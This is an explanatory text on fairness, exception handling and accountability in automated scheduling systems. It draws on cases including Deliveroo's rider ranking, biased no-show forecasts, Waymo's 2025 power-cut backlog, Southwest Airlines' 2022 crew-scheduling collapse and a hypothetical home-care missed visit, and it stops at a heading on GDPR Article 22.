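Help also depends on staff having time to give it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) followed nine outpatient services at an English hospital trust. The supplier had already removed sex and ethnicity from the model that predicted missed appointments. In the first phase, staff called between 3% and 39% of the eligible patients, and were often unsure whom to call or whether it was their job. Missed appointments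 fell significantly in three services, but all three were also trying other remedies. In a tenth service that joined later, attendance among the highest-risk patients did not improve significantly.

Flagel reports a review in which three trials of targeted calls cut the risk of a missed appointment to a median of 0.61 times its previous level, but the evidence that overbooking works was very uncertain. Some researchers still recommend overbooking. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care*, for example, proposes using forecasts for "strategic double booking". A clinic that uses both targeted calls and double booking must update its forecasts after the calls. If calls cut a 30% risk to 18%, the chance that two such patients both turn up rises from 49% to 67%, so a schedule based on the old figures would cause more waiting than predicted.

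### When the forecast is wrong for one group

Real forecasts can be too high for some groups and too low for others, unlike the accurate ones assumed in the overbooking example. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of Epic's model on 92,457 patients in Texas. More than 142 organisations use the model. Given one patient who missed an appointment and one who didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the one who missed it only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

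| Group | Missed appointments predicted for every 100 that occurred |
|---|---|
| All patients | 99 |
| Hispanic | 101 |
| Black | 86 |
| White | 105 |
| Other groups, or race not recorded | 127 |

The overall figure is almost perfect because the errors cancel out. Which patients are harmed depends on how a clinic uses the forecast. If the clinic overbooks, patients in the last group will share slots more often than their attendance justifies. If it phones patients the forecast rates as high-risk, some Black patients who need a call won't get one. A forecast that passed a fairness check for one use needs another check before the clinic uses it for something else.

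### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Workers can lose out in a similar way when a planning system treats different absences as the same. Until November 2020, riders in Italy for the food-delivery company Deliveroo could book shifts in advance, but the best-ranked chose first. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*, describes how it worked:

1. Deliveroo forecast demand for the week and created a matching number of shifts.
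2. It scored each rider's *reliability*, which fell when the rider booked a shift and didn't log in within 15 minutes of its start, and *participation*, meaning how often the rider was available from 8 to 10 p.m. between Friday and Sunday.
3. Riders with the highest scores could book from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m. and the rest from 5 p.m.

Riders could cancel without losing points up to 24 hours before a shift. After that, an absence lowered the score whether the rider had overslept, had fallen ill, had a sick child or was on strike. A rider with a lower score then booked later, when others had probably taken many of the weekend evening shifts. Those shifts counted towards participation, so one absence could make it harder to recover the lost points.

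Three local trade unions sued. At the end of December 2020, the Court of Bologna held that the system was *indirect discrimination*, meaning that an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Italian law protects workers' beliefs, and the court held that this protection covers trade union activity, including strikes. Deliveroo argued that a striking rider could log in and make no deliveries. The court answered that logging in required travelling to the work area, which is incompatible with a strike.

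Deliveroo also claimed that riders could cancel until the start of a shift without harm, but its contract and website contradicted this. Deliveroo gave the court no evidence of how the algorithm worked. This counted against the company because it had to disprove discrimination once the unions had presented facts that suggested it. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the decision. The employers' organisation IOE adds that the court told the company to change the algorithm, although Deliveroo said it had already stopped using it.

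The order has no figures on how many shifts any group lost. The legal test was whether the rule could put people at a disadvantage, so the case is stronger evidence of a faulty rule than of a large effect. Deliveroo could also have avoided the fault. A witness said the company could protect a rider's score after an accident or a technical failure, so it was able to make exceptions.

A company could correct this bias by letting riders record a legitimate reason for an absence, but a record of who went on strike could also help it discriminate. Deliveroo could have avoided collecting that record by leaving every absence during an announced strike out of the score, whatever the reason. For illness, a person would still have to decide what proof to require and hear disputed cases.

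### Fair treatment and the appearance of it

Workers' opinions are a poor test of whether a system allocates work fairly. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, where 50 workers collected ordered goods from shelves using lists of about 20 items. Half, chosen at random, scanned a bar code to get each list from a machine. The others got theirs from a person who secretly followed the same algorithm (Washington University's Olin Blog).

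Workers who thought an algorithm chose their lists rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference, and worked 15.6% to 17.9% faster. The researchers made sure the lists were equally difficult, so fairer lists can't explain the result. McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* attributes it to workers' belief that the procedure was fair.

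Fifty workers is a small sample, but a second field experiment with different workers gave similar results, and the effect lasted beyond the first day. Only one of the two groups dealt with a person, which might have affected their speed for other reasons. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the gains were largest among workers who cared most about fairness, which supports the researchers' explanation. It also notes that the warehouse paid by the hour, so faster work didn't by itself raise anyone's pay.

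The effect may not carry over to other workplaces. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes conflicting results in earlier research, with gains when workers value consistency, especially if they expect a human manager to be biased. If workers under AI management accept lower pay without losing motivation, as the paper reports, an employer could treat them worse and see no warning in staff surveys or output.

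A firm should record who gets which shifts, hours and routes, and separately ask workers whether they think the process is fair. If the records show an even split but workers feel cheated, the firm may need to explain its rule for assigning work better. It has to change the schedule if one group gets most of the late shifts, even if workers are content.

### How to find and repair a bias

**Choosing the groups and harms.** People have to decide which differences matter before software can measure them. An audit of about 74,000 imaging appointments at a Toronto children's hospital, *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging*, found inequities linked to low income and language barriers but no discrimination by sex. If the hospital had checked only sex, it would have concluded its schedule was fair. Patients and workers should help decide what to check,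 because they know of harms the data may not show, such as an appointment or shift that ends after the last bus.

Dividing work unequally isn't always unfair. The managers in Ferreira and Cermeño León's experiment may have been right to give experienced analysts more of the complex cases, but that would be unfair if the agency judged all analysts by how many cases they finished.

**Measure the gap.** Suppose 400 Black patients wait 13 minutes on average and 1,600 others wait 10, and individual waits have a standard deviation of 15 minutes. The standard error of the difference is

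15 × √(1/400 + 1/1,600) ≈ 0.84 minutes,

so the three-minute gap is more than three standard errors and is unlikely to be chance. With a tenth as many patients, the standard error would be 2.65 minutes and the same gap would prove little. A small clinic may need to collect a year of data before it can tell.

The analyst also has to choose what to adjust for. If the clinic compares Black and white patients who have the same predicted risk, the gap will largely disappear, since the optimiser uses only the risk. But the bias arises from the difference in predicted risk, so this adjustment would hide it. Adjusting for the type of appointment is more reasonable if some treatments overrun more than others. A statistician can calculate either figure, but deciding which differences justify a gap is a moral question for the clinic's managers.

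**Find the cause.** The analyst can rerun past days with one part of the system changed at a time.

| Change in the rerun | Likely cause if the gap closes | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Replace predicted risks with the rates that each group really had | Inaccurate forecasts | Correct or retrain the model |
| Give everybody the same risk | Real differences in attendance, or errors in predicting them | Help patients attend, or change the objective |
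| Let interpreters work on any day | A constraint that forces some patients into crowded Tuesdays | Pay for an interpreter on a second day |

In Samorani and colleagues' comparison, the gap disappeared when everyone had the same predicted risk, but not when the model only lost its socio-economic data. This suggested that the gap came from how the optimiser used the forecasts.

Engineers can calculate the loss from each bias correction, such as the 1% and 14% losses in the clinic study. Whoever owns the objective has to decide which losses to accept, just as they decide its other weights.

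After a repair, the clinic should measure waits again. It should report each group's wait in minutes as well as the gap, because it could close the gap by making everyone wait longer, much as Boston's school plan would have done with early starts. It should also check groups the repair wasn't meant to help. A repair for Black patients might move the longest waits to people who need an interpreter, and an average for all non-Black patients wouldn't show that.

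### Planners have biases too

A reasonable objection to this procedure is that it hands decisions back to people, who are often the source of the bias. In *Implementation of a 3-Tier Priority System for Emergency Department Patients' Follow-up*, a study of orthopaedic referrals at an American hospital, the odds that a Black patient's follow-up visit got scheduled were about 0.3 times those of a Hispanic patient, and differences in insurance didn't explain the gap. The study had only 48 Black patients and doesn't show whether staff, patients' circumstances or something else caused the gap, but such a gap can clearly arise without an optimiser.

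Scheduling software is easier to test for bias than a shift manager's decisions because an analyst can rerun it with one fact changed. If moving a customer's address across a street changes her delivery from morning to evening, the analyst can trace the reason. An analyst can't rerun a manager's past decision this way, and the manager may not know the reason for it.

But handing everything to software doesn't remove human choices. Someone at Deliveroo decided that a strike should count as unreliability, and the software applied that decision to every rider. A biased objective affects every depot, not just the one a biased manager runs, but a firm can also correct it everywhere at once.

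A firm should check people's decisions the same way it checks the software's. Suppose a manager approves 80 of 100 shift-swap requests from day staff and 60 of 100 from part-time staff. The difference is about three standard errors, so it needs an explanation. There may be a good one, such as a shortage of people on the shifts that part-timers want to leave, but the firm should ask someone other than that manager to judge it.

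The system can also hide names and photographs from planners when they don't need them. But a planner who can't identify the customer can't use private information about her unless someone has already recorded it in the system.

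## Handling exceptions and disruption

Checks, overrides and bias corrections all start from a plan. When a van breaks down or a storm closes an airport, the planning system sometimes can't produce a usable one, and a person has to decide what to do next. How well that works depends on the information the system provides and on how many other decisions the person has to make in the same hour.

### When the system should hand over

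Four conditions call for an escalation.

| Condition | How software can detect it | In the repair firm |
|---|---|---|
| No valid plan | The optimiser finds that no plan meets every hard constraint | Paul's van breaks down before the gas repair |
| Missing or old data | A program checks the age of every input | Ines's phone has sent no location for half an hour |
| Unfamiliar input | A program compares the job with past jobs | A school wants forty boilers serviced |
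| High stakes | The decision exceeds an authority limit | A postponement would leave a customer without heating |

Unfamiliar input is the hardest to detect, because a learned model returns a forecast for any job. The firm needs a separate test, such as sending the planner every job larger than 99% of past ones. Such a test catches only the unusual features that somebody thought to measure. If a road floods for the first time, the job list looks normal and the first sign is a late van. A growing gap between planned and actual times should therefore also trigger an escalation.

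Suppose the firm is using the punctual plan, and Paul's van breaks down at 9:10 on the way to D. An alert that reads "no feasible plan" would leave the planner to work out the rest. A useful message contains more:

| What the planner needs | Message |
|---|---|
| The decision | Who does the gas repair at D, due by 10:00? |
| The change | Paul's van stopped at 9:10; the location report is two minutes old |
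| The obstacle | Nobody else at work holds a gas licence |
| The options | A neighbouring firm's technician could arrive at 10:12, Paul could arrive at 10:40 in a spare van, or the firm could postpone the job |
| The deadline | 9:47, when the neighbour's technician will otherwise start another job |
| The default | Without an answer, Paul gets the spare van and the customer hears of the delay |

While it waits, the system should continue any work that leaves the planner's options open. Ines can keep to her route, and the system can reserve C for her, since she could reach it at 11:55. But the system shouldn't tell the customer at D that the visit is cancelled.

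An automated system can safely stop and wait for a person's decision only if stopping harms nobody. A timetable that hasn't been sent out can wait twenty minutes, but a driverless car that stops in a junction blocks traffic.

### Why staffing for the average fails

Suppose a company has twenty driverless delivery vehicles, and each needs five minutes of remote help every two hours. That makes 100 minutes of work in every 120, so one person could do it all and would be busy 83% of the time.

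The figure looks efficient, but it hides the waiting. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula for queues gives the average wait as the length of a request multiplied by the busy share and divided by the idle share:

5 × (5/6) / (1/6) = 25 minutes.

With only twenty vehicles, the wait is nearer ten minutes, because a stopped vehicle sends no new requests. A second helper would cut the wait to about a minute, though each helper would then be idle for more than half the shift. A manager who looks only at average workload will be tempted to remove the second helper.

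If a disruption triples the requests, each vehicle needs help after every 40 minutes of driving, and keeping up would take two and a half helpers at once. A single helper can answer twelve requests an hour, which is as many as eight moving vehicles produce. Vehicles therefore keep joining the queue until only eight are moving and the other twelve are waiting for help.

A larger fleet copes better with random variation in requests for help, but not with a surge that has a single cause. Two thousand such vehicles would keep 83 people busy on average, and chance alone would rarely raise that number above about 110. A power cut or snowstorm that tripled the requests would raise it to 250. Few companies will pay 250 people to wait for a rare bad day, so most have to prevent some of the requests, make delayed responses harmless, or find extra helpers fast.

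### San Francisco's power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where the company Waymo operates robotaxis. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog and that delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and hadn't yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

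The overload took time to develop. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's product director told city supervisors that the cars had handled the early stages of the outage without much trouble, and that the difficulties came as it lasted into the evening.

City dispatchers also had to wait to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo blamed the same surge for the slow answers, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. An emergency line needs its own staff, whom the company doesn't reassign when other queues grow.

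Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Waymo's account fits that view, since the cars' basic rule for dark signals worked thousands of times. But nobody outside the company can calculate how many helpers would have been enough. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo did not tell California's regulator how many cars stalled, and said only that they had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

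Waymo's main remedy is to tell its cars about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. The cars then send fewer requests for human checks, which helps far more than answering each request slightly faster. Some crossings therefore happen without a human check, so the company needs evidence that these checks seldom caught mistakes.

Another remedy is to group the requests. If thirty cars in one district report dark traffic signals within ten minutes, a supervisor can decide once how all of them should behave there. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may have had to free particular cars first. A helper who sees one car at a time can't work out which ones to free first.

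Eventually Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in waves. But preparing for power cuts addresses only one of the causes that can stall many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations. By August the company was operating in 15 American cities, and its cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

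### Hospital robots that call busy staff

Even without a disruption, a planning system can overload people by creating work for them when they are already busy. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) examined this in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* by simulating delivery robots. The simulation replays 33,079 recorded transport requests, about 360 a day, from the university hospital in Freiburg, Germany. Human transporters carry most items, and two robots can take some. But someone has to load each robot and receive the delivery, and staff must also clean the robot after it carries specimens or instruments.

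The researchers compared several rules for choosing between a person and a robot:

- **Forecast with staff time.** For each new request, the program simulates what would happen to the whole queue if a person or a robot took it, including the minutes that workers would spend helping the robot. It picks the option with the least predicted lateness.
- **Forecast without staff time.** The program makes the same calculation as if robots needed no help, although in the simulation they still do. The researchers also tested a version limited to about as many robot trips as the forecast with staff time.
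- **Random choice.** Robots take a similar number of trips, picked by chance.
- **Idle-worker check.** The program uses the forecast with staff time, but sends a robot only if idle workers are available for both loading and receiving.

Lateness in the table is the average number of minutes late per request, with urgent specimens counted four times. The fourth column covers the arrangements in which transporters did some or all of the work of helping the robots.

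| Rule | Robot trips a day | Calls to staff a day | Trips begun with no transporter idle | Weighted lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0 | 0 | – | 0.97 |
| Idle-worker check | 1.4 | 3.6 | 21% | 0.99 |
| Forecast with staff time | 2.6 | 6.5 | 46% | 1.08 |
| Random choice | 2.7 | 6.7 | 18% | 1.12 |
| Forecast without staff time, limited trips | 2.6 | 6.8 | 59% | 1.17 |
| Forecast without staff time | 6.6 | 16.5 | 27% | 1.24 |

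Counting staff time cut lateness by 0.16. Part of the reduction came from sending fewer robots, since the average robot trip was worse than a human delivery. With the number of trips held about equal, lateness still fell by 0.09, so the forecast also helped select better trips.

Even with the better forecast, robots called people at bad moments. A robot needs a transporter at each end of a trip, but every transporter is busy when many requests are waiting, which is when a robot seems most useful. When transporters did all the helping, robots using this forecast waited 8.1 minutes for each worker, compared with 5.8 under random choice, and 56% of their trips were late. The limited forecast, which left out staff time, did far worse. It gave robots urgent specimens on 95% of their trips, usually when transporters were busy, and 96% of the robots' trips were late.

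The robots also relieved transporters less than the accounts suggested. In the same arrangement, the forecast with staff time freed, on paper, 4.7 minutes of staff time a day, but transporters still had to postpone as much of their other work as they did without robots, because the calls came when that work was due.

The idle-worker check nearly halved the calls and brought lateness close to that of human transport. Most of that improvement came from sending fewer robots, and the check freed only 6.5 minutes of staff time a day, compared with 11.9 for the forecast alone. Siwek and Świetlicka added the check after seeing where the other rules went wrong, so it should be tested afresh.

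The results depend on assumptions about staff. Each simulated worker was unavailable for a fixed share of every half-hour and always answered a call, whereas a real nurse may be with a patient for an hour or ignore the robot. Item types were also assumed, because the hospital's records didn't include them. Service was measurably worse with robots than with human transport only when workers were unavailable 80% of the time. Letting robots leave items in a receptacle, without anyone there to receive them, halved the gap in lateness.

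A planning system should treat the people who help it as a limited resource, like vans or charging points. For example, a robotaxi company could check whether any helpers are idle and refuse new trips into a blacked-out district when all of them are busy.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Southwest's crew-scheduling software kept running throughout the airline's operational collapse, but it was no use because staff had fallen behind in updating its data. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, described the sequence to the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*.

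| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21–23 December | A winter storm stopped almost all Southwest flights at Denver and then at Chicago Midway, the bases of a quarter of its flight crews |
| 24 December | The weather problem had become a crew-scheduling problem |
| 26 December | Southwest decided to cancel two thirds of its flights for three days |
| 30 December | Normal flight levels resumed |

Southwest's crews generally work three-day assignments that take them across the country. If the airline cancels the first flight, the crew isn't in place for its later flights. Southwest normally cancels flights in batches well before departure, which gives schedulers time to rearrange the crews. During the storm it cancelled flight after flight at short notice, and schedulers couldn't record the changes fast enough. Without current records, the software couldn't find new crews for the uncovered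 flights. The chief executive, Bob Jordan, later said the software was trying to solve problems "that were already in the past".

When cancellations break crew assignments faster than schedulers can repair them, the backlog causes more cancellations. Suppose schedulers can repair 100 assignments an hour, and cancellations break 130. After ten hours, 300 repairs are waiting, and each new one takes three hours to reach the front. A flight that loses its crew two hours before departure won't get a new one in time, so the airline cancels it too, which breaks more assignments.

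At the same hearing, Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, described the manual work. Schedulers matched crews to aircraft with pencil and paper. Southwest had pilots and planes but couldn't bring them together. It lost track of where some crews were, and pilots spent hours on hold trying to reach the schedulers. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers instead of piloting, and the airline flew 517 empty aircraft to get planes and crews back into position.

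Although the union was in a dispute with management, its account of the backlog agrees with Watterson's, but they disagree about the underlying cause. Murray blamed years of neglect, pointing out that the program for rerouting aircraft took little account of crews, and that other airlines used the same crew software during the storm without trouble. The union had warned about the scheduling system for years, and a similar failure in October 2021 had led to more than 2,200 cancellations. Watterson gave more weight to the storm's severity and shortages of winter equipment.

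Southwest Airlines' final summary and action plan (2023) lists three problems in the crisis: poor winter equipment, waves of late cancellations that forced staff into slow manual work, and weak communication between teams. The supplier of the crew software then developed an upgrade for clearing a backlog of broken crew schedules, a function that the airline had badly needed and the old software lacked.

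Cancelling two thirds of the flights worked because it stopped new problems from arising faster than people could solve them. Murray objected that the airline made the cut crudely and separated more crews from their aircraft. But the full schedule ran with few problems from 30 December, so the cut probably shortened the crisis, and an earlier one might have spared many passengers a trip to the airport.

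Southwest Airlines cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers during the 2022 holidays, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). The penalty was for Southwest's treatment of customers, as its customer service was similarly overloaded. The department's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023) describes callers who got a busy signal or waited for hours, late or missing cancellation notices, and slow refunds. The department closed a separate investigation into whether the airline's schedule had been realistic, without making a finding. Southwest denied breaking the law.

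Only $35 million of the penalty was payable in cash. The department credited $33 million for loyalty points that Southwest had already given passengers and $72 million for a promise of $90 million in future vouchers. Two years later it also dropped the last $11 million cash instalment, in return for the $112.4 million that the airline had spent on its operations control centre, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025). Fortune (2023) reports that the disruption had cost Southwest more than $1.1 billion, which gave the airline a far stronger financial reason to prevent another one than the penalty did.

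### Do people lose the skill to take over?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge predicted a different weakness forty years earlier. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about people who supervise automated factories and power plants, and her argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the tasks they can't.
2. People then do the work less often, so their skill fades and they find it harder to recall what they know.
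3. They also lose track of the current situation. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but an emergency leaves no time for that.
4. When the automation fails, something unusual is probably wrong, so the person needs more skill than usual.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She also warned that the first people to supervise such systems were relying on skills from years of manual work, skills that their successors would never acquire.

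Her evidence is stronger for the value of skill than for its loss. She cites studies in which experienced operators brought a plant smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while beginners overshot. But these studies compare experts with beginners, not with experts who have spent a year watching a screen. The paper doesn't measure how quickly experts lose their skill, and the same evidence is missing for planners.

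The Southwest case supports the first step of the argument. The airline's software regularly rearranged aircraft in more routine disruptions, but people had to handle the worst one. The case doesn't show that the schedulers had lost their skill, because a well-practised team would also have fallen behind. Waymo's experience during the power cut counts against the idea that people get only the hardest cases. Many of the requests were for people to confirm a crossing that the cars were designed to handle, so the difficulty was the number of requests.

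Overload and lost skill can make each other worse, though. If the remote helper for the twenty delivery vehicles is out of practice and needs eight minutes for each request instead of five, the workload rises from 83% to 133%. A team can therefore become too small even when the number of requests stays the same. Operators are most likely to lose skill where exceptions are rare, as at the repair firm. Bainbridge notes that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice during normal work.

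### Practice, reserves and simpler plans

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't practical. The repair firm's planner could build one day's routes by hand every fortnight, before looking at the system's plan, and then send out the better of the two. If the firm records how long the planner takes and how the manual plan compares with the system's, it will also find out whether the planner's skill is fading.

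Staff can't rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses. In a drill, a trainer can replay an old disruption and change one fact, such as which road is closed. Drills should also test the whole organisation with several times the usual number of requests. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, but that training couldn't help a dispatcher who was on hold with its hotline. Ringing the hotline during a simulated surge would probably have exposed the problem.

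After the collapse, Southwest trained employees from other departments to help the crew schedulers at short notice. It also set criteria for when its teams must escalate a worsening situation. Such criteria should include the age of the backlog. In the example with 100 repairs an hour, a backlog of 100 is already an hour old, and managers can act before it is three hours old.

When a firm can't repair the best plan quickly enough, it needs a simpler one that requires fewer decisions. A parcel company could send drivers to their usual territories in their usual order and postpone everything that isn't urgent. The company should decide in advance who may order the switch and at what size of backlog, because the backlog grows with every hour of delay. Where stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would have the system shut down automatically.

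She also argues that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because software that compensates for a fault can hide it until the fault is beyond anyone's control. A routing system that absorbs each delay by using slack from later in the day will appear to work normally until the slack runs out, so it should show planners how much is left.

There is little evidence that these remedies work. Southwest ranked sixth of the ten largest American airlines for punctuality in 2022 and eighth for completing its flights. In the first nine months of 2025, it ranked third for both. The Department of Transportation attributes the improvement to the airline's investments, especially in the control centre. But Southwest changed its software, equipment, staffing and management at the same time, and a ranking based mostly on ordinary days can't show how it would handle another such storm. Watterson said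 an outage of the government's system for pilot notices had tested some of the changes in January 2023. That was a much easier test, because the outage didn't produce a backlog of broken crew assignments.

None of this evidence separates the effect of drills or manual practice from other factors. A company with many depots could measure that effect by running monthly drills at a randomly chosen half of them for a year, then having all of them work through the same simulated disruption. Comparing the two groups on planners' speed, mistakes and remaining backlog would show whether the drills were worth their cost.

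## Who answers for the outcome

Suppose a home-care agency promises that a carer will reach Vera, who is 82 and has diabetes, by 9:30 each morning to give her insulin and breakfast. One Tuesday nobody comes, and at two in the afternoon her daughter finds her ill and calls an ambulance.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:45 | A planner releases 60 routes after looking at them for 15 minutes; Amina's has four visits, ending with Vera at 8:50 |
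| 8:20 | Amina starts her third visit, to a man just home from hospital, which the planning system expects to take 20 minutes |
| 9:10 | The system calculates that Amina can't finish at Vera's before her shift ends at 9:30, and moves the visit to a list of unassigned visits |
| 9:25 | Amina leaves the man's flat, and her phone shows that her route is complete |
| 14:00 | Vera's daughter arrives |

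The agency could truthfully report that Amina saw Vera's name on her phone that morning and went home without visiting her. It could also report that the planner had approved the route, but together these statements would still leave out most of what went wrong.

| Step | Fault | Who could have prevented it | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Dropping a visit cost the same whether it was for insulin or for shopping | The director, who approved the penalties | A dated list of penalties with the director's name |
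| Constraint | The end of the shift was a hard constraint, but Vera's deadline was only a typed note, which the optimiser didn't read | The employee who recorded her needs, and the supplier, whose form had no field for a medical deadline | Vera's entry with its history of changes, and a copy of the form |
| Forecast | 20 minutes for a visit that took 65 | The supplier, and the agency if it had seen earlier errors | The forecast, the model's version, and the length of past visits of this kind |
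| Approval | 15 seconds for each route | The manager who gave one planner 60 routes | The time each route was open, and what the screen showed |
| Execution | Nobody read the list, because the planner was covering for an absent colleague | The duty manager | The time of the alert, who received it and who opened it |

At 6:45, the planner had almost no chance of preventing the harm, because a plan for Amina to reach Vera at 8:50 broke no rule. Amina had a slightly better chance, because she could have phoned the office. But the system moves visits between carers every day, so a visit that disappears from her phone has usually gone to a colleague. The duty manager had the best chance that morning, because Vera's name was on the list from 9:10, when there was still time to send someone else.

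Because several people could each have prevented the same harm, their responsibility doesn't divide into shares that add up to 100%. The manager who left the list unread is still responsible, even though the supplier's form was missing a field.

### Blame and control

An inquiry might still hold only Amina responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names people in her position after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control, and the technology keeps its reputation.

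One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that had started automatically, which made the accident worse, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the operators relied on a substitute reading that was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

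In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A home-care agency would reason the same way if it said its software had worked correctly because Vera's visit had appeared on a list.

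Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that blame depends partly on what evidence exists when people first ask who is at fault, which is a good reason to keep records.

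Elish's paper is mainly about public perception in the United States. She chose the cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is. The operators in those cases also made real mistakes. After the Uber test car killed the pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. They didn't charge the company, although its software had misclassified the pedestrian and its engineers had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The driver deserved some blame, but she had no say in the decision to disable the braking.

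### Responsibility should follow power

A fairer principle is that people should answer for a result to the extent that they had the power to change it.

| Person | What they could have changed | Visits affected |
|---|---|---|
| Amina | Whether to phone the office | One |
| Duty manager | Who reads the list | Every unassigned visit that day |
| Director | The penalties and the number of planners | Every visit the agency makes |
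| Supplier | The form, the forecasts and the alarm | Every visit at every agency that uses the software |

To be responsible for an outcome, someone must have had power over it and must have known, or had a duty to know, the relevant facts. The supplier had never heard of Vera, but it should have known that some home-care visits have medical deadlines. The director may not have known how the penalties worked, but it was the director's job to find out before approving them. Without that duty, managers could escape responsibility by staying ignorant.

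The principle also applies when a firm changes who has the power to decide. If Amazon enforced its staffing recommendations, as it planned to in one of its roadmaps, it would no longer be fair to hold warehouse managers responsible for staffing. An agency that names Amina's planner as the "human in the loop" has to give the planner enough time to read the routes and the right to hold one back.

Vera shouldn't have to work out which of these people failed her. The agency made the promise, so it should explain what happened and compensate her, then recover part of the cost from the supplier if the software was at fault. Similarly, American regulators penalised Southwest Airlines rather than its overwhelmed crew schedulers.

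### The supplier's share

A supplier should answer for what only it can see or change. In Vera's case, that includes leaving a field for medical deadlines off the form and failing to warn that the model was trained on few visits to people just home from hospital. It also includes the default penalty, if the supplier knew that most agencies never change it. The agency should answer for the penalties it approves, the data it enters and the staff it provides to deal with alerts.

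Contracts can blur this division of responsibility. A small agency has little bargaining power, and the supplier's standard terms may make the agency responsible for checking every plan without giving it the ability to do so. A better contract would require the supplier to list the conditions under which its forecasts are unreliable, announce changes to the model and hand over its logs after an incident.

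European law is also increasing the supplier's direct liability. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. If a defect in planning software injures somebody like Vera, she can claim compensation from the maker without proving carelessness. The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date. A bad weight that the agency chose wouldn't normally be a defect in the software.

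### What to record

Besides the data and settings behind each plan, the agency should save evidence of what each person knew and could do:

- who approved each weight, penalty and authority limit, and which sample plan they saw
- who changed a rule or a client's details, and what the entry said before
- what the planner's screen showed, how long it was open and how many other routes were waiting
- when an alert appeared, who received it, and whether that person had the authority and the staff to act on it

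In Louisville, a log of changes would have shown who added the disputed 5,000 stops to the school-bus routes.

A timestamp can also mislead if the log shows only "approved by planner, 6:45", because that helps the agency blame the planner. Recording that she approved 60 routes in 15 minutes would direct attention to the manager who set her workload. The agency should keep the log where neither it nor the supplier can alter it unnoticed, and should limit access because the same data could be used to watch planners all day.

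### The law

Five sets of rules apply to different parts of this problem.

| Law | Whom it could help | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Amina, and perhaps Vera | Has applied since 2018 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Amina, if she works through a platform | Four countries met the December 2026 deadline |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Amina, if the system assigns work by her behaviour or traits | Due to apply from December 2027 |
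| New South Wales amendment on digital work systems | Amina | Passed in February 2026; in April its main duties had not started |
| American predictive-scheduling laws | Amina, if they cover her employer | In force in Oregon and several cities |

Most of these laws protect the worker who receives the schedule. Vera would rely mainly on ordinary contract and negligence law, and on care standards.

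### Article 22 and the Amsterdam rulings

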